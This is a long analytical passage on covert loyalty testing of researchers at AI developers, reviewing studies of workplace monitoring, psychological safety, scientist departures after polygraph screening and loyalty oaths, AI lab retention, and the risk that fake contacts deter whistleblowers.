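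Ziegelmeyer and his co-authors also gave participants Falk and Kosfeld's questionnaire, which asks how motivated people would be in imaginary jobs. These answers did resemble the original ones. To find out why, the researchers ran the game with another 228 people, who all received a flat fee whatever they chose. With no money at stake, the hidden costs of control significantly outweighed its benefits.

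People may therefore express more resentment in a survey than they act on when doing so would affect their income. A laboratory that asked its researchers how they would react to a fake recruiter could easily overestimate the loss of effort. But employees usually aren't paid for reporting a suspicious contact and lose nothing by keeping quiet. The version with a flat fee may be the better guide to reporting, although its participants also knew that their choices would not cost the other player any money.

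The game is also an imperfect model of a laboratory because its players were strangers who met once, while a researcher may have worked for the same manager for years. The economist Bruno Frey suggested in 1993 that control does more damage in close working relationships than in distant ones. If he is right, an anonymous game would understate the harm.

The game also measures average generosity, whereas security can depend on the least loyal person. A company might accept slightly less effort from 999 researchers if this stopped the thousandth from copying its model weights. However, the minimum in the game prevents selfish players from giving less, just as a download limit prevents a thief from taking more. A covert test can only catch or deter people, so a laboratory could lose some of its staff's effort without any guarantee of preventing theft.

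### The average effects of electronic monitoring

There is much more research on electronic monitoring, in which employers use cameras, software or location trackers to record what staff do. Two meta-analyses have averaged results across many of these studies. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) covers 73 samples with 17,512 people. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) covers 70 samples from 63 studies. The two teams searched much of the same literature, so their results are not independent.

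The table gives correlations between monitoring and four outcomes. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and zero means no straight-line relationship. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals, which show how uncertain each average is.

| Outcome | Ravid and colleagues | Siegel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −0.02 (−0.12 to 0.08) | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.04) |
| Stress | 0.19 (0.15 to 0.23) | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.17) |
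| Performance | 0.05 (−0.01 to 0.12) | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.03) |
| Misconduct | No separate figure | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.16) |

These are small effects. Take a correlation of −0.10 with job satisfaction, and pick one monitored and one unmonitored employee at random. The monitored one would be the less satisfied of the two about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if monitoring made no difference. For stress, the larger of the two estimates gives a figure of about 61%. (These conversions assume groups of equal size and scores that follow a bell curve.)

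A small average effect can still matter to a security team. Suppose staff are split into two equal groups, and half of all staff would report a suspicious approach. A correlation of 0.10 could mean that 55% of one group would report it, compared with 45% of the other. If each group received 20 approaches, the team would hear about 11 from the first group and nine from the second. This example is hypothetical, since none of the studies measured such reports.

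Workplaces also differ widely around this average. For job satisfaction, Siegel and colleagues estimate that the true correlation varies between studies with a standard deviation of 0.14, so the range within one standard deviation of the average is −0.24 to 0.04. Monitoring may therefore harm satisfaction more than twice as much in some workplaces as it does on average, and in others it may do no harm.

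Neither team found that monitoring clearly improved overall performance. Ravid and colleagues found a small positive correlation of 0.11 between monitoring and performance of core tasks. Their expanded 2022 version, with 94 samples, again linked monitoring to stress but found no evidence that it improved performance. *The Invisible Eye?* offers a counterexample from two field studies. In the first, employees did better on measures of call quality when less time passed between assessments. Frequent checks may help people whose work is easy to measure and who can learn from the results, but neither condition applies to researchers who expect a fake recruiter to approach them.

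Siegel and colleagues found no correlation between monitoring and stress in laboratory experiments, but a correlation of 0.16 in field studies. Short experiments could miss much of what employees feel, because a student who performs a dull task for an hour has no job to lose. But most of the field studies compared people who were already monitored with people who weren't, and monitored jobs may be more stressful for other reasons.

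Half of the studies that Siegel and colleagues used date from 2009 or earlier, and the field studies come disproportionately from call centres. AI researchers have more freedom in how they work than call-centre staff, and many could find another job more easily. They might object more strongly to monitoring, or accept it more readily because they understand what a thief could take.

### Openness and intrusiveness

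Ravid and colleagues also compared different kinds of monitoring and found larger effects than for monitoring itself. The more an employer told staff about the monitoring, the better their attitudes to work (a correlation of 0.24, from 13 samples). A randomly chosen employee under more open monitoring would have a better attitude than a randomly chosen employee under more secretive monitoring about 64% of the time.

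Openness was also associated with a stronger feeling that the employer was fair (0.22) and supportive (0.37). Perceived support is central to positive deterrence, but its estimate comes from only five samples, with a confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.66. There were too few studies to tell whether openness reduces stress or improves performance on main tasks.

The researchers counted monitoring as more intrusive when it covered more of what people do, singled out individuals or gave them less say in how it works. More intrusive monitoring was associated with worse attitudes (−0.17) and a lower sense of fairness (−0.16) and autonomy (−0.22). It was also associated with poorer performance (−0.22), although that result is based on six samples and could be close to zero. People tended to see monitoring as fairer when they had more control over it (0.26).

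A covert loyalty test covers only a brief part of someone's working life, but it is intrusive because it singles out one person, gives them no say over the timing or method, and probes their private loyalties. Ravid and colleagues class monitoring thoughts and feelings as the most invasive kind of monitoring. They found few studies of it, so their average for intrusiveness mostly reflects milder practices.

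These results support telling staff that tests occur, as the schemes that ask for advance consent do, but they show less clearly how much this would help. Few of the studies included anything like a staged friendship, so the correlation of 0.24 may understate the difference between an open policy and a secret one.

### Why monitored people may break more rules

Siegel and colleagues found slightly more misconduct among monitored employees, with a correlation of 0.09 across 11 samples. They define misconduct broadly, including wasting time on the internet, working slowly and mistreating colleagues, and the figures come from employees or their co-workers. Only one sample came from a laboratory study. Employers may well introduce monitoring because staff already break rules, so the misconduct could be causing the monitoring.

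Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*, tried to separate the two explanations. They first surveyed more than 100 employees in the United States and found that those under monitoring were more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions, damage property and steal office equipment. They then gave another 200 employees a series of tasks and told half of them that they were under electronic surveillance. That half cheated more when they had the opportunity.

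People behave well partly because they fear punishment and partly because they follow their own conscience. Monitored participants were more likely to regard the person in charge of the surveillance as responsible for their own conduct. Thiel and colleagues conclude that monitoring weakened participants' sense of acting on their own choices, and with it their sense of moral responsibility.

Fair treatment reduced this effect. The researchers varied how respectfully the administrator treated participants and whether participants received the cash they had been promised. Monitored people who felt fairly treated were less likely to cheat. Employers can apply this by giving staff a say in where monitoring stops and by explaining how they will use the data. The article does not report effect sizes, so we can't tell whether fairness removes most of the extra cheating or only a little.

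This is compatible with the call-centre experiment by Nagin and colleagues, in which some employees cheated more when their employer seemed to catch less cheating. The call centre checked for one specific kind of false claim, and Thiel and colleagues accept that targeted monitoring can deter misconduct when punishment follows quickly, as when a shop films its tills. They expect it to backfire where an employer also depends on employees' consciences, as a laboratory does when it relies on researchers to keep its methods confidential.

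Covert tests could make researchers feel either more or less responsible for security. Researchers who know that the security team stages approaches might decide that dealing with spies is that team's job. But they also have to decide for themselves how to respond to a test, and a laboratory that thanks them for reporting an approach treats them as part of its defences. The effect may depend on whether staff hear about the programme mainly through thanks or through punishments.

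Surveillance may also undo the benefits of giving people freedom at work. *Workplace Surveillance*, a research overview from Ethical Systems, cites a 2012 study by Jensen and Raver on employees who manage their own work. Self-management can increase trust and reduce misconduct, but it is unlikely to do so if the employer adds surveillance. Frontier AI developers often let researchers choose their own methods. A researcher who has that freedom and then discovers a covert test may conclude that the employer never really trusted them.

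### What workers hid in a Chinese factory

Observation can also lead honest people to hide things that would help their employer. Ethan Bernstein studied this at a large mobile-phone factory in China for *The Transparency Paradox* (2012). The factory had an open floor so that managers could see every production line. Bernstein placed Chinese-born students on the lines as ordinary workers, without telling their co-workers that they were also observers.

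The students soon learned that workers had faster ways of doing their jobs than the official ones. When a manager came near, the workers switched back to the official method, and they taught the newcomers to do the same. They hid their improvements because explaining an unapproved change to a manager took time and could lead to trouble, not because they wanted to cheat the company.

Bernstein then ran an experiment in which the factory hung curtains around four randomly chosen production lines. Managers could no longer watch these lines from across the floor, but the factory still counted what each one produced. Over the following months, output on the curtained lines rose by about 10% to 15% compared with the others. Workers behind the curtains experimented more and shared their improvements within the team.

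The experiment took place in a real workplace, lasted for months and measured output rather than opinions. But it involved only four curtained lines in one factory, and the workers knew they had curtains. Some of the gain may have come from the attention they received, or from working as a closer group. The curtains also gave privacy to a whole team, whose members could still see one another.

The closest equivalent in a research laboratory is probably contact with outsiders. Researchers learn a great deal from informal conversations at conferences. If they suspect that any friendly stranger may be a tester, they could avoid these conversations or stop mentioning them to managers. The security team would then hear about fewer odd contacts, even if staff remained loyal. This is a guess based on the factory workers' behaviour. Avoiding these conversations would also have a security benefit,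 since people who talk less to strangers give away fewer secrets.

### Psychological safety and the reporting of mistakes

Amy Edmondson, who studies organisational behaviour, found that better-led hospital nursing teams recorded more medication errors, apparently because their members were more willing to admit them. A low number of reported mistakes can therefore reflect fear as well as good work.

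In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), Edmondson studied 51 teams at a manufacturing company. To measure psychological safety, she asked members how far they agreed with statements about their team, such as "If you make a mistake on this team, it is often held against you." She also measured how much each team sought feedback, discussed errors and tried new methods, and asked people outside the team to rate its performance. Teams with greater psychological safety did more of this learning, and teams that learned more performed better.

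Edmondson also found that a team's belief in its own ability did not predict learning once she accounted for psychological safety. Brilliant, confident researchers at an AI laboratory may still keep quiet about a lost laptop. But Edmondson studied only one company and did not vary psychological safety experimentally, so teams that perform well may feel safer because they have fewer failures to explain.

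A much larger body of evidence supports the basic association. *Psychological Safety* (2017), a meta-analysis by Frazier and colleagues, combined 136 samples covering more than 22,000 individuals and nearly 5,000 groups. People who felt safer shared more information and engaged in more learning, and these relationships were much stronger than the average effects of electronic monitoring. Method may explain part of the difference. In many of the studies, the same employees rated both their psychological safety and their behaviour, so a generally positive or negative outlook could affect both ratings.

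A covert test could make researchers slower to admit a security mistake if they have seen a colleague face an awkward interview over a deleted message. It might also have no effect, because people can resent their company's security department and still trust their own team. Edmondson's measure concerns the team, and researchers normally admit a mistake first to a colleague or immediate manager.

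A laboratory has some ability to limit the damage to trust through its choice of who runs the test and who knows about it. If an immediate manager arranged the test or saw the result, the deception would come from inside the team. If outside testers told the manager nothing, the team's trust in the manager would be less at risk. But if the manager knew about the programme and kept it secret, the team might not care who had hired the testers.

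### Why deception might do more harm than monitoring

An employee who notices a camera can conclude that the company checks everyone, perhaps as an ordinary precaution. But when employees learn that a new friend was a tester, they know that someone spent days or weeks lying to them on the company's behalf. The lies suggest that the employer is willing to act in bad faith towards honest people, who may then doubt its other assurances, including a promise that nobody will suffer for admitting a mistake.

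Discovering a test also changes how staff interpret past and future events. They may wonder whether last year's conference contact was real, or whether a new colleague who complains about management is trying to draw them out. Monitoring rarely casts this kind of doubt on personal relationships. Word also spreads beyond the people tested. If testers approach 40 people in a laboratory of 1,000 and each tells ten different colleagues, up to 440 people will know, and most of them will have heard only a colleague's account.

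Experimental economists have long worried about this kind of damage, and many refuse to deceive participants. Jamison, Karlan and Schechter tested this concern in *To Deceive or Not to Deceive* (2008). They deceived some participants in an experiment, revealed the deception and later invited everyone to a second experiment. The deception affected which people came back and, to a lesser extent, how they behaved. This gives qualified support to the economists' rule against deception. But the researchers misled students about a game, which is far less personal than an employer's test of loyalty.

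### Why it might do less

A covert test is brief and rare, perhaps one staged conversation in several years, whereas monitoring software runs every working day. The test need not record private messages, count keystrokes or affect a performance review. An employee who reports the approach and is thanked immediately may remember it as a success, and could feel more confident dealing with a real recruiter.

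How staff react also depends on what they expect. People who handle valuable secrets may accept checks that would offend an office worker, especially if they know that other states are trying to recruit their colleagues. If senior executives undergo the same tests, staff have less reason to see a test as a judgement on their own character. This fits Falk and Kosfeld's finding that workers minded a minimum less when the experimenters imposed it.

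Testing staff only rarely may not remove the strain, however. Ravid and colleagues found that stress correlated about as strongly with continuous monitoring (0.18) as with monitoring that collected data periodically or stored it for later (0.21). People may feel stressed because they could be under observation at any time, even if they seldom are. The comparison is loose, because even the periodic monitoring in these studies was probably far more frequent than a loyalty test. But a programme meant to deter betrayal depends on staff not knowing when they are being tested, and some honest people will find that unpleasant.

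The research gives a laboratory good reason to expect a covert test to reduce goodwill somewhat, and to reduce it more if staff see the test as unfair or unexplained. Monitoring has small effects on average, which is evidence against a collapse in trust. But a covert test could do more harm than those averages suggest, because discovering a lie may hurt much more than working under a known camera. None of these studies compares employees who discover a loyalty test with similar employees who never faced one, so it remains unclear whether deception does more or less harm than monitoring.

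### An experiment that could separate testing from deception

Researchers could measure the effect of covert testing by randomly assigning teams at several technology companies to three groups. The first group would receive ordinary training on how to respond to recruiters. In the second, some members would also have a staged conversation with someone who identified themselves as a tester. In the third, the tester would have the same conversation under a false identity and reveal the truth a few days later. Comparing the second and third groups would show the effect of the deception, because the tests would otherwise be the same.

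All members of each team would answer questions about psychological safety and whether they felt distrusted, before the test and again one month and six months after it. Answers from members whom nobody had approached would show whether resentment spread through the team, and the six-month answers would show whether it faded.

Because surveys can exaggerate resentment, the researchers would need to measure behaviour too. Company systems already record many small security mistakes, such as a file sent to the wrong address or a lost access badge. The researchers could count how many of these mistakes staff reported before anyone contacted them. If self-reporting fell in the third group but not in the second, the deception would be the likely cause.

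The study would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.10 between two equal groups, researchers would need about 390 people in each, provided that everyone responds independently. But members of the same team influence one another. With teams of ten and a modest correlation of 0.1 between teammates, they would need about 745 people per group, or roughly 2,250 in all, so several companies would probably have to take part. A smaller study could still detect a severe loss of trust.

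An independent ethics committee would need to approve the deception in an experiment on covert loyalty testing, and participants would probably have to agree beforehand to a study that withheld some details. People who agree may object less to secret tests than colleagues who refuse, and companies willing to take part may already treat their staff better than others do. The experiment could therefore underestimate the harm of a secret programme at a laboratory where relations are poor.

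## Do scientists leave laboratories that put them under suspicion?

Resentment over a loyalty test harms a laboratory far more if it leads researchers to resign. Nobody seems to have counted resignations after a covert test. The closest evidence comes from three episodes in which American scientists were openly suspected: polygraph screening at the nuclear weapons laboratories, a loyalty oath at the University of California, and a federal campaign against Chinese economic espionage. Scientists left their jobs in all three, but pay, budgets or politics could explain many of the departures.

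### Polygraph screening at the weapons laboratories

The US Department of Energy has three nuclear weapons laboratories: Los Alamos, Sandia and Lawrence Livermore. Until 1999 the department used polygraphs only to investigate particular incidents. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) recounts that the department began screening staff that March, after intelligence suggested that China had stolen weapons secrets and after Wen Ho Lee became a suspect. The number of people it planned to screen then changed repeatedly.

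| Date | Decision | Staff covered |
|---|---|---|
| March 1999 | Department starts screening | About 800 |
| August 1999 | Department proposes to include more contractors | 3,000 |
| Autumn 1999 | Congress expands the programme by law | 13,000 |
| December 1999 | Energy secretary says a smaller programme would be enough | 800 |
| 2000 | Congress expands it again | Up to 20,000 |
| 2006 | Department ends most routine screening | 2,000 to 2,500 |

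These tests were open. According to the National Research Council, staff received written notice, gave their consent and could stop the examination at any time, although those who refused could lose access to a programme. A covert test gives staff no such choice. But a polygraph examiner asks employees directly whether they have committed espionage or sabotage, which may offend them more than a staged chat at a conference.

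Scientists objected to the Department of Energy's (DOE) polygraph programme before it had grown. *DOE lie-detector tests for employees criticized* (Saldarini, 1999) reports that more than 300 weapons designers at Los Alamos signed a petition against it. In *Polygraphs and Security* (Sandia National Laboratories, 1999), a group of senior scientists and engineers at Sandia warned that the tests could drive away talented staff and put off applicants. They reasoned that suspicion can damage the career of someone who wrongly fails a test, even if an investigation later clears them. Their warning was a forecast, since they had no departures to count.

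The Society of Professional Scientists and Engineers, which represented staff at Livermore, also opposed the tests. The Los Alamos Study Group, a campaign organisation, says employees found it insulting that the new security measures called their loyalty into question. Fleck (2000) reports in *Labs Report Hires, Morale Plummeting* that Los Alamos's director, John Browne, made the same point to members of Congress.

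Some of the opposition was specific to polygraphs. An expert panel that reviewed the laboratories for a House committee in 2000 found that many staff had a "very negative" attitude to the test. The panel thought this was partly because scientists prefer precise and reliable techniques, and the polygraph is neither, as the Congressional Research Service notes. A staged approach would avoid some of that criticism, but not the complaint about loyalty.

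### Who left, and for what

*Polygraph Bill Raises Concerns* (Hoffman, 2000) reported that several scientists had abandoned weapons work at Los Alamos in 1999. Some may have stayed at the laboratory, since a scientist could avoid the polygraph by moving to a project that did not require it. William Sullivan, an engineer at Sandia, told Hoffman that if classified work became threatening enough, people would stop choosing it. An AI developer could suffer the same loss without any resignations if its best researchers declined to join projects that required testing.

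Hafner (2000) gives the most detailed departure figures from the time. Annual attrition at the leading government laboratories had traditionally been about 4%, but had recently passed 10% in some fields, especially advanced computing and biotechnology. It reached 11% in some of Sandia's computing groups and 12% in parts of Livermore. At Los Alamos, the rate among scientists in the computing division had more than doubled in two years. The worst affected group was the Advanced Computing Laboratory, where 14 of the 34 full-time staff had left within a year or were preparing to leave.

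These losses followed the start of screening, but they also came at the height of the dot-com boom. A senior scientist on $90,000 could earn 50% more at a private company, often with stock options as well. NASA's Ames Research Center, which is not a weapons laboratory, was losing senior engineers to start-ups too. Departures from the weapons laboratories rose mainly in fields that Silicon Valley wanted, but they should have risen in all fields if suspicion had been the main cause.

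Two of the people Hafner interviewed suggest how the causes combined. Pete Beckman, a computer scientist, left Los Alamos in April 2000 for a software company, and four colleagues joined him. He said he had not minded earning 30% less than in industry while the job was fun, but "you can only put up with so much". Dave Rakestraw, who left Sandia to co-found a company, said Lee's prosecution had affected the laboratories. He also blamed growing competition for research money and mentioned the chance of becoming very rich.

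Budgets were another cause. According to Fleck, money problems led Sandia to hire fewer than 100 people in 2000, down from more than 400 the year before. Congress had also limited laboratories to spending 4% of their budgets on research of their own choosing, down from 6%. *Scientists Leaving Ignition Facility* describes plunging morale on a Livermore project with large cost overruns and uncertain funding. Senator Pete Domenici of New Mexico told the Senate that the laboratories were struggling to keep scientists, and named research cuts and travel restrictions alongside the security problems, according to the Congressional Record's *Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act, 2001* (2000).

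In an interview for Route Fifty's *Lab focuses on retaining staff* (2000), Browne said that overall attrition at Los Alamos had not changed much in five years. He accepted that the laboratory had lost people in key fields such as computer science, but said that private-sector jobs and the research and travel cuts mattered just as much as security. Browne had an interest in reassuring the public, but his account is compatible with Hafner's, because even severe losses in a small group hardly affect overall attrition. In a laboratory of 7,000 people, 14 departures would raise the turnover rate by only 0.2 percentage points.

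Later figures give no sign of a continuing exodus, although polygraph screening remained in force throughout the period they cover. The Government Accountability Office's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2005) put turnover among staff with critical skills at 3.92% across eight nuclear weapons sites in fiscal years 2000 to 2003, including retirements. Sandia lost 438 such staff in those four years, about 4.3% of its 2003 total per year, and hired 866.

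The figures lack data for Los Alamos in 2000 and 2001 and for Livermore in 2000, which covers the height of the crisis. The technology boom also ended during the period, so staff who still resented the polygraph had fewer other jobs to move to. None of the published figures compares people who faced the test with similar colleagues who didn't.

Los Alamos treated the loss of its computer scientists as a pay problem. In July 2000 it told the government that they were leaving at twice the rate of other staff, and asked to pay them more. The Government Accountability Office reports that the lab received approval the following month for higher base salaries and hiring bonuses. Higher pay can compensate people for an unpleasant workplace as well as match an outside offer, so the lab's response does not rule out suspicion as a cause.

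Suspicion may have affected recruitment more than departures. A Los Alamos spokesman said in The Christian Science Monitor's *At labs, tighter security poses security threat* (2000) that the number and quality of applicants had not fallen, but that more people were turning down offers. He said hardly any Asian or Asian-American candidates now accepted the most sought-after posts. He gave no figures, but the pattern is hard to explain by pay alone, because software companies were attracting candidates of every background, while most of the security investigations had targeted Asian and Asian-American scientists.

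### What the official reviews concluded

Two official reviews blamed security measures for serious harm to morale, but neither measured departures. In 2000 the government asked two former members of Congress, Baker and Hamilton, to examine the temporary loss of two hard drives containing nuclear secrets at Los Alamos. In *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation* (2000), they found that recent events had "devastated" morale and productivity, and wrote that the laboratories' ability to attract and keep top people had "already been eroded".

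In one of the anonymous comments printed in the report, a staff member said that the emphasis on punishment had driven out half the laboratory's computing scientists in three years. That rate of loss is far higher than most that Hafner reported, and Baker and Hamilton did not check the claim. The staff they met were also upset by FBI interrogations, crime-scene tape in their offices, colleagues' legal bills and a recent fire. Baker and Hamilton mentioned that polygraphs might be speeding up departures, but said it was beyond their review to judge whether the security gained was worth it.

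The Commission on Science and Security, led by former deputy defense secretary John Hamre, reported in 2002 that collaboration between scientists and security staff had been badly damaged. It recommended using polygraphs mainly for investigations and only sparingly for screening. In *Science and Security at Risk*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Hamre described a collapse of trust. He still thought employers should check on the people they trust, and argued that checks which are "transparent, unobtrusive, and selective" need not demoralise anyone. A covert test cannot be transparent, though it can be selective and, until someone discovers the deception, unobtrusive.

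The Energy Department first proposed to keep its polygraph programme unchanged. According to its *Counterintelligence evaluation regulations* (2006), most of the comments the department received in 2003 were critical, and some managers at the weapons laboratories worried about morale and recruitment. The final rule of 2006 ended routine polygraphs, but staff would still face one if they were selected at random, a review raised questions about foreign ties, another agency required it, or investigators were looking into a specific incident.

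The Department of Energy attributed the change to the practice of intelligence agencies and the National Research Council's doubts about screening, so it was not an admission that polygraphs had driven scientists away. The department kept random tests because it thought they deterred better than predictable ones. Staff therefore still faced some unpredictable testing, and none of these sources reports whether that affected resignations.

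### The University of California loyalty oath

In 1949 the regents who govern the University of California required its staff to swear that they were not Communist Party members. Many professors objected that the university had no business demanding proof of their political loyalty. In August 1950 the regents voted 12 to 10 to dismiss 31 faculty members who had refused to sign. The regents withdrew the oath in 1951, and in 1952 California's Supreme Court ordered the university to reinstate those who had sued.

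Berkeley lost several leading physicists. Gian Carlo Wick refused to sign the loyalty oath and moved to the Carnegie Institute of Technology. Geoffrey Chew resigned in protest and went to the University of Illinois, but returned to Berkeley in 1957. Wolfgang Panofsky signed the oath but left for Stanford in 1951 because of how the university had treated his colleagues. He later became the first director of the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, which competed with Berkeley in particle physics.

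Panofsky's case is the most relevant to covert testing because he had, in effect, passed the test and still left. A laboratory that counts only the people who fail a test or complain about one may overlook colleagues who resign on their behalf. The departures over the oath are also unusually good evidence of motive, because physicists gave the oath as their reason at the time and other universities did not offer the kind of wealth that start-ups offered in 2000.

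But a few famous names don't show what share of scientists left, and most of the faculty signed and stayed. The dispute over the oath was also public, concerned political freedom and academic tenure, and ended in dismissals. A covert test that leads to no punishment would give people less reason to resign in protest, but one that got an honest researcher fired could easily provoke a similar reaction.

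### Scientists of Chinese descent after 2018

The US Justice Department launched the China Initiative in 2018 to prosecute economic espionage and trade secret theft. Many of its cases against academics concerned undisclosed ties to China rather than spying, and several collapsed. The department ended the programme in 2022 after critics said it encouraged suspicion of people of Chinese descent.

In 2023, the sociologist Yu Xie and four colleagues published a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent who held tenured or tenure-track posts at US universities. Of these, 72% said they did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42% were afraid to conduct research, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. People who were already worried may have been more likely to answer, and many of those who had thought about leaving may never do so.

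Xie and colleagues therefore also used the addresses on scientific papers to track researchers' moves. The number of US-based scientists of Chinese descent who left for another country rose from about 900 in 2010 to about 2,600 in 2021. Of the three episodes, this one has the best evidence on departures, because the data cover thousands of people and record what they did.

The rise began well before 2018, however, while China was spending more on research and recruiting scientists from abroad. The later years also include the pandemic and a general decline in relations between the two countries. The figures are consistent with the idea that the initiative sped up departures, but they can't isolate its effect.

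Scientists who fear that prosecution will bring prison, bankruptcy or the loss of a career also have a far stronger reason to leave than those who might meet a fake recruiter. The study is more useful for anticipating which scientists would react to loyalty tests. If testers often posed as Chinese agents, or mainly approached researchers with family in China, those researchers could reasonably conclude that their employer suspected them because of their origins. The refusals at Los Alamos also suggest this.

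### Retention at frontier AI developers

In May 2025 the venture-capital firm SignalFire, which tracks people's careers through public profiles, reported that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still with the company after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were also eight times more likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic than the other way round, though part of that imbalance may reflect OpenAI's larger size at the time.

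These figures predate most of the counterintelligence hiring of 2026, so they provide a baseline but don't measure how researchers respond to tighter security. They also don't separate researchers with access to model weights from other staff. Public profiles can't show whether someone resigned or was dismissed, as three OpenAI researchers were in 2026. A developer could answer the question much better from its personnel records, by comparing resignations before and after a new measure among staff who were subject to it and staff who were not.

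People who have left AI developers have mostly cited money, research freedom and safety. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and said the company had put products ahead of safety. He joined Anthropic the same month. Public statements are an imperfect guide to why people leave, since those with confidentiality agreements are unlikely to describe security measures that drove them out.

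### Would safety-minded researchers accept the tests?

Some researchers join an AI developer because they think the technology could be catastrophic in the wrong hands. They have more reason than most to accept strict security, since a stolen model could defeat the purpose of their work. Gladstone AI used a similar argument to suggest that many of the best researchers would put up with surveillance.

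The weapons laboratories offer some support for this view. Baker and Hamilton met scientists who were angry about the investigations but still deeply committed to security. They wanted sensible rules and a chance to comment on them beforehand. People who choose secret work may also accept checks they knew about when they joined. Government Executive's *Agencies, employees spar over lie detector tests* (2000) notes that random polygraphs were routine at agencies such as the CIA and the Secret Service, whereas the weapons laboratories imposed screening on scientists who had taken their jobs without it.

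Safety-minded researchers might instead be the first to leave. They depend on their employer's word about matters they cannot check, such as whether it will delay a dangerous model, so they have the most to lose if a deception makes them doubt that word. Leike's resignation shows that a commitment to safety can lead someone to leave after losing confidence in a company's leaders. Panofsky left over a principle even though he had met the university's demand.

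Both predictions could be right, but about different security measures. A researcher might welcome locked rooms, small access lists and searches at the door, yet resign over a colleague who pretended to be a friend. On this evidence, strict rules are easier to defend to such researchers than deception, especially if they helped write the rules. But none of the three historical cases involved covert tests, so this distinction remains a reasonable guess.

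### Why people with good offers leave first

Whether someone resigns depends on their alternatives as well as on how offended they are. Suppose two researchers resent deception equally, and each would give up $100,000 a year to avoid working for an employer that deceives them. One has an outside offer worth $50,000 a year less than their present job, so they leave. The other's best offer is worth $300,000 less, so they stay.

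The researchers who leave are likely to be those whose skills rivals value most. A small rise in turnover could therefore do serious damage, as the loss of 14 computing specialists did at Los Alamos. Low turnover is also poor evidence that staff don't mind being under suspicion, because some may be waiting for shares they would forfeit by leaving, and others may need their employer to sponsor a visa.

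AI researchers can probably leave more easily than weapons scientists could. A bomb designer who left Los Alamos for a software company usually had to give up weapons research, whereas an AI researcher can do almost the same work at a competitor, often for similar or better pay. An AI developer may therefore lose more people than the modest turnover at the weapons laboratories after 2000 would suggest.

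### How one careful developer could lose talent to its rivals

Researchers who resign take their knowledge with them. Even if a confidentiality agreement forbids them to share particular secrets, they still remember which experiments failed. If, for example, covert tests caused 20 extra resignations a year and 15 of those researchers joined competitors, the tests might spread more know-how than they protect, even without any spying.

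The effect of resignations on the whole field depends on how well the new employers guard what they learn. For example, a foreign state might have a 2% chance each year of stealing a method that only one careful developer knows. Covert tests might cut that chance to 1%, but a researcher who resigns over them might take the method to a rival with a 10% chance of theft. If the two risks are independent, the chance that the state obtains the method from at least one company is 1 − 0.99 × 0.90, or about 11%, which is more than five times the original risk.

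These numbers are invented, and the result is much less alarming if the rival would soon have discovered the method anyway. Testing could also attract researchers who want to work somewhere secure, and put off applicants who plan to steal. The argument applies to any unpopular precaution, including useful ones, so it cannot by itself justify weak security. But a developer should count the knowledge that leaves with honest staff when it estimates what a test would protect.

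A rule requiring all frontier developers to run the tests would give researchers less reason to leave, because they could no longer escape the tests by joining a competitor. The rule would probably have to come from a government, since companies that agreed on such terms among themselves might violate competition law. Even then, researchers could leave for a university, a start-up below the rule's threshold or a developer in another country.

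## Could covert tests silence whistleblowers?

Researchers who resent covert tests may also stay in their jobs but stop raising concerns, and managers would find that harder to notice than a resignation. The risk is greatest when a tester poses as someone a whistleblower might turn to. RAND describes how recruiters disguise themselves, so a security team that wants a realistic test may imitate a journalist, a regulator or a safety group.

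A researcher might believe that managers have hidden a dangerous test result from the government. A stranger who claims to work for a safety institute then writes to ask whether staff are worried about the new model. An honest answer might prevent harm if the stranger is genuine, but it could count as disloyalty if the stranger works for the security team. The researcher has no quick way to find out, and saying nothing carries no personal risk in either case.

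A chilling effect occurs when people hold back from lawful speech or reporting because they fear the consequences. It can arise even at a laboratory that has never used a fake journalist, if staff suspect it might use one.

### How many fake contacts would be enough

Suppose an employee values speaking out at 10 points, and exposure would cost them 30. With a genuine contact the chance of exposure is 20%, so the expected cost is 6 and speaking out is worth 4 overall. Now suppose that a share q of the available contacts are testers. Talking to a tester achieves nothing and always exposes the employee. The expected value of speaking out becomes:

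(1 − q)(10 − 0.2 × 30) − 30q = 4 − 34q

This is negative once q exceeds 4/34, or about 12%. An employee who believes that one contact in eight is a tester would therefore keep quiet. The table shows how the threshold moves when one assumption changes.

| Change to the example | Believed share of testers above which the employee keeps quiet |
|---|---|
| No change | 12% |
| Genuine contacts expose the employee 30% of the time | 3% |
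| Genuine contacts expose the employee 10% of the time | 19% |
| Exposure costs 15 points instead of 30 | 32% |
| Testers never reveal who spoke to them | None, if staff believe the promise |

The points are invented, and few people weigh such a decision so neatly. But the example shows that a few tests could silence employees who were already close to saying nothing. It also shows why legal protection matters, since protection reduces what employees stand to lose if they are identified.

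Staying free to criticise an AI developer can be expensive for its employees. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that in 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

### Whistleblowers usually choose whom to contact

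Supporters of covert tests have a good answer to this calculation, because testers normally approach the employee, whereas whistleblowers normally approach a journalist or an official themselves. If a laboratory stages 30 approaches by fake journalists in a year and real journalists make 20, then 60% of the approaches are tests. But an employee who calls a newspaper's published number will reach the newspaper, so q, the probability that the contact is a test, is close to zero for that call.

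On this view, staff can protect themselves by ignoring uninvited messages from strangers and looking up the contact details of anyone they want to report a concern to. This also protects the laboratory, because foreign agents who pose as journalists rely on staff answering such messages too.

Covert tests could silence whistleblowers if they imitate official reporting channels. Even an employee who searches carefully for a place to report may find a copy of a regulator's web form, or an "anonymous" drop box that the security team runs. Once staff hear about one such decoy, they have reason to doubt every other channel, including the company's own ethics line.

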